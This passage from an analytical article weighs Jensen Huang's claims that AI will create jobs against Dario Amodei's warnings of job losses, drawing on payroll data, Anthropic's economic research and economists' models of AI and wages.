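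None of this directly refutes Huang, who was talking about the total number of software engineers. If a tenth of developers are under 26 and their number falls by a fifth, the profession shrinks by only 2%, and modest hiring of older developers would make up for it. His figure of 10% a year is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. At that rate, 100 developers would become 133 in three years. If the number under 26 fell from ten to eight, the number of older developers would have to rise from 90 to 125, an increase of 39%. A boom that large among experienced developers should be easy to see. The economists report nothing like it for experienced workers in exposed jobs generally, although losses in customer service could be hiding some of it.

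### Where experienced engineers will come from

Companies that hire only experienced engineers depend on others to train them. This concern came up after Huang's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026, and the Stanford economists' explanation for their results makes it more pressing. They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in books and taught in degrees, more easily than the knowledge people pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and without a first job they can't gain the practical knowledge that would make them worth hiring.

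Each company has a reason to let others train juniors, who cost money to teach and can then move to a competitor. If AI levels skill, as Choudary expects, the problem would ease because juniors with good tools would catch up quickly. But LeadDev reports that a Google study of how people use its AI products suggests AI instead widens experienced workers' lead. This is weak evidence because the study measures how much people use the products and excludes paid business access, where much professional engineering happens.

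If Huang is right about demand, the problem should partly correct itself, because experienced engineers would become scarce and expensive and companies would start training juniors again. That could take years, and payroll data up to June 2026 showed no sign of it. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an exchange quoted by Boot.dev, that discouraging people from becoming software engineers means "we're going to run out of software engineers." He was criticising people who make gloomy predictions, but employers who don't offer first jobs probably discourage graduates more than such predictions do.

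### Whether the two positions fit together

Huang's 2024 advice is consistent with his 2026 hiring claim, because companies could want more engineers even if most people don't need to learn to program. He was already hiring programmers in March 2024 and said so at the time. At Startup School he still expected people to stop writing code by hand, and he told young people that "systems thinking", or reasoning about how a whole system fits together, would be the new programming. He recommended physics, chemistry, biology and computer engineering.

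But his message to students choosing a degree has changed. In Dubai he reversed the advice to learn computer science and, when the minister asked about degrees, talked about biology. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in May, he said it would be "hurtful" to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the country turned out to need more of them than ever, and that "we have to be mindful of how we communicate". A student who dropped computer science in 2024 after seeing the Dubai clip would have misunderstood him, but the mistake was easy to make. Hinton has admitted that he spoke too broadly about radiologists. Huang's remark about programming needs the same correction, most of which he made at GTC.

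## The dispute with Dario Amodei over total employment

Huang and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagree about how AI will affect total employment, which could fall even if the numbers of radiologists and programmers both grew. Nvidia invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so both men profit from the AI boom.

### Amodei's warning and Huang's answer

Amodei warned in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Companies were then using AI mainly to help their staff, but he expected them to start having it do the work instead. In one future he described, cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. So he agrees with Huang that AI will bring growth, but they disagree about how many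 people will have jobs.

American unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and a rate of 20% about 27 million more. Unemployment didn't reach 10% within a year, the early end of the forecast, but the five years run until May 2030, so it's too soon to call the whole forecast wrong.

Huang answered in July 2025, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*. He called Amodei and others issuing warnings "really, really consequential and smart people," but said that "scaring people goes too far." He granted, as he would again at Milken in 2026, that Amodei would be right if people had no new ideas and humanity never needed more than today's work. Huang thinks history shows otherwise, because people who can do more have always thought of more to do. Farmers became far more productive,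 he said, and it isn't as if "everybody ran out of work." He concluded, "Some people will lose jobs. But many new jobs will be created." He expected higher GDP and more jobs overall.

The history of American farming supports Huang on total employment and Amodei on disruption. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Other work replaced those jobs, but the shift took several generations. It is still under way in other countries. Michael Milken, who interviewed Huang at the Milken Institute (2025) two months before the Axios interview, mentioned an estimate that the most modern farm technology might eliminate half a billion jobs.

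Axios also asked about long-haul truckers. Huang suggested that trucks could drive themselves between cities while the drivers switched to short local trips and slept at home. That may well be a better job, but if the truck drives itself for most of the route, the same freight needs far fewer hours of human driving. Huang didn't say where the extra freight needed to keep all the drivers employed would come from.

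Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told Axios that starting a conversation about entry-level jobs was "a matter of pragmatism" and that companies making AI have an obligation to be open about its effects. Clark was defending the decision to give the warning, and didn't address Huang's argument about new ideas.

### How the two positions moved in 2026

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create an underclass of people with very low wages or no work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei softened his position in May and hardened it again in June.

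Amodei's softer version was close to Huang's. On stage with JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon, he said companies can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, but that the second option "requires creativity." *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. In Amodei's example, AI automates 90% of a job, the worker concentrates on the other 10%, and productivity rises tenfold. The firm would then have to sell ten times as much to keep all its staff. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause a "big disruption" before the economy adjusts.

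In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments to prepare. His proposals include wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and a universal basic income if the losses prove permanent. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work*, published the same month, admits that the company cannot say how much displacement is unavoidable, a much more cautious position than predicting a range of 10% to 20%.

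Huang became blunter over the same period. By June he was calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) chose as a quote of the day in *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense*. In July he used the same phrase for the idea that AI will "destroy half of the American jobs", in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. In a talk at Chapel Hill with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, he said it was "just nonsense" that "all the jobs are going to be eliminated", according to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that when Ezra Klein of the New York Times interviewed him later in September, Huang said "Enough predictions" and called the record of AI doomers "literally horrible".

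Amodei hadn't made either of the predictions that Huang called nonsense in July and September. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs is a small fraction of half of all jobs, and even at 20% unemployment, four in five workers would still have a job. Because the claims Huang rejected were much larger than Amodei's, someone could agree with Huang on both and still expect the worst unemployment since the 1930s.

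Huang still conceded that AI would eliminate some jobs. In late August, Fox Business asked him about a warning of mass unemployment from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. "Some jobs will be eliminated," he replied, as quoted in Fore (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*. According to a Chinese account of the Klein interview on Huxiu, he also repeated his exception for jobs that are little more than one task, such as certain telephone customer service jobs.

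Klein also pointed out that software companies increasingly want senior engineers, and asked whether they still need many juniors. Huang told him to wait two years, because the first students to have spent a whole degree with generative AI haven't graduated yet. His forecast usefully includes a date, roughly the autumn of 2028, but it addresses how skilled the graduates will be rather than Klein's question of whether anyone will need them. Lance Ulanoff, who had defended Huang's best-known saying the year before, was unimpressed by the interview and called Huang disconnected from other people's lives in TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*.

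### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In May 2026 Huang said that executives who blame layoffs on AI are lazy, arguing that AI hadn't been useful for long enough to cause them. At that month's Milken Institute conference, he said that "AI in the last several months became useful." He credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the first system of its kind to do really productive work.

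Huang's timeline does cast doubt on some companies' claims that AI led to their layoffs. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, cut 500 jobs in May 2025, 5% of its staff, and cited AI "reshaping every industry", as Axios reported at the time. If Huang is right, useful AI was still many months away. Axios's later report on Huang's job claims notes that companies increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs, though some analysts think they are mostly moving money elsewhere. But AI can lead to job losses before it can do the work. A company could truthfully blame AI if it cut staff to pay for computing, or stopped hiring because it expected AI to be good enough the following year.

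Huang's argument also weakens his own case, because if AI became useful only in early 2026, earlier job counts can't show whether useful AI destroys or spares jobs. At the same Milken event, he cited the rising number of software engineers as evidence that AI leads to hiring, but by his own dating he had only a few months of relevant data. Radiology is a partial exception, because software that reads images is older than AI agents.

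Huang's claim about when AI became useful is also hard to reconcile with his statement to a Milken Institute audience in May 2025 that every job would be affected, and "immediately". A job can be affected without disappearing, so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other, but a technology that wasn't yet useful could hardly have been changing every job. If AI was useful in 2025, some of the executives he called lazy may have been right.

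### Jobs in factories and data centres

Huang's claim that building chip plants, computer factories and data centres creates jobs doesn't depend on how useful AI is. He said in August 2026 that "hundreds of thousands of jobs are being created as we speak." At Chapel Hill he put American investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion for the year. Boak (2026), in *AP Exclusive*, reports his argument that AI can bring back the factory jobs politicians have promised for decades.

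The jobs are real, and some pay very well. Fore describes a planned data centre in Piketon, Ohio, where a job managing a power-generation project pays $140,000 to $170,000. The median household in the area earns about $55,000. Nvidia has committed up to $105 billion to support the same project.

It is less clear how long the jobs will last. Huang told the Milken audience in May that the build-out had created hundreds of thousands of jobs "for the next four or five years", but he left out that limit in August. Axios points out that many of the construction jobs are temporary and that a finished data centre employs far fewer people. Suppose that companies build ten data centres a year, each needing 1,000 builders for a year and 100 permanent staff afterwards. By the end of the fifth year, there are 10,000 construction jobs and 5,000 permanent ones. If building then stops, only the 5,000 remain.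 Construction jobs last as long as companies keep building, and the number of jobs depends on how fast they build. In September 2025 Huang told Channel 4 News that the skilled trades would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year", which over five years would multiply the workforce by 32.

Factory jobs should last longer, because a plant that assembles computers needs workers for as long as it has orders. So far they haven't lifted total manufacturing employment. Axios reported that American manufacturing employment was still below its post-pandemic peak in July 2026, although the data centre boom had raised demand in some parts of the sector.

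Huang gave no source for his figure of half a million jobs, but it's plausible for an investment of this size. That would be about 0.3% of the American labour force, while Amodei's lower figure implies 10 million more people unemployed. Even if Huang is right about the build-out, it may have little effect on which of them is right about total employment.

### What the employment figures show

The best-known finding that AI has had little effect on employment comes from Amodei's own company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg explains that McCrory used government data to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not risen faster in the first group. McCrory also didn't expect AI to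 raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

This is strong evidence against mass replacement by the middle of 2026, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish a result that embarrassed its chief executive. But unemployment figures count only people without jobs who are looking for work. A graduate who can't find an office job and takes one in a shop counts as employed, and one who goes back to university isn't in the labour force. McCrory himself notes that hiring of young people has weakened in the most exposed jobs, in line with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors.

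McCrory's other figures weaken this objection. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades, so there is no sign that many of them have given up on work. But prime age usually means 25 to 54, which leaves out most new graduates. In July, Axios looked at other recent studies and also found that AI was changing how people work without replacing them in large numbers.

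McCrory notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff. His evidence stops in mid-2026, only months after Huang says AI became useful. It counts against the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, but it can't show what will happen in the forecast's remaining years.

### Whether AI could do the new jobs too

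Klein raised the most serious objection to Huang's argument. When automation destroyed jobs in the past, people moved to new ones that the machines couldn't do. But AI is a general technology, so it may have learned the new jobs too by the time people have moved. Klein asked why there wouldn't be mass unemployment if AI ends up cheaper than hiring a person. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha describes Amodei's version of the objection. People would normally move to other kinds of mental work, but AI is also well placed to do that work, so how AI affects people might end up depending on their general ability rather than their profession.

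Huang replied that work would change massively but that AI would create more jobs than it removed. He said that calculations of job losses leave out human ambition, and that new industries arise because people want to give their children a better life, look after their parents, travel and get rich. In a second Chinese report, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, 董 writes that Huang aimed this criticism at economists in particular. Huang also cited $500 billion of venture investment in AI companies over six months as a sign of the businesses to come.

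Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do the "lump of labour" fallacy, and teach first-year students about it. But ambition creates demand for things, which becomes demand for workers only if workers are the best way to make them. The Jevons paradox has the same limit. More train journeys increased the demand for coal only until the railways switched to diesel. Klein had granted that people would want more and asked who would do the work, which Huang didn't say in his answer.

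It matters even more because Huang himself expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, within the next few years. He said this at Chapel Hill and added that elements of it had effectively arrived. He argues that offices will still need people because a company can't connect itself to an AI service and "just sit back". According to IANS, he said companies would still have to give the AI purpose, context, information and access to tools.

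That describes companies well today, and it fits McCrory's finding that people with more expertise get better results from Claude. But supplying context is itself intellectual work. A system that can do the full range of such work could gather most of the context itself, and setting a company's purpose has never taken many people. Definitions of AGI vary widely, so Huang may mean a weaker kind. If so, the historical pattern could well hold, but his forecast of AGI would be less significant than it seems.

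Economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much AI will be able to do. Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management expects cheaper services to raise demand enough to increase employment, as coal use rose in Jevons's day. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected little disruption because he estimated, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He was writing before AI agents could do a day's programming, and his estimate assumes that AI affects a small share of tasks.

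In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model what happens if that share keeps growing. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, and automation advances slowly enough, wages can rise indefinitely, much as Huang expects. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. People might still find work then, but if a machine can produce an hour's worth of someone's output for $2, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than $2 an hour.

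Growth alone wouldn't prevent this. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) covers three scenarios for the American economy that Anthropic published in September 2026. Annual output reaches $33.6 trillion by January 2030 without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, which is about 32% more than without AI. Yet Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that faster automation could bring knowledge workers flat wages or job losses, while owners of capital take a larger share of income. The scenarios are models of what might happen, and their results depend on Anthropic's assumptions, but they do show that GDP could grow as Huang predicts without the job growth he expects.
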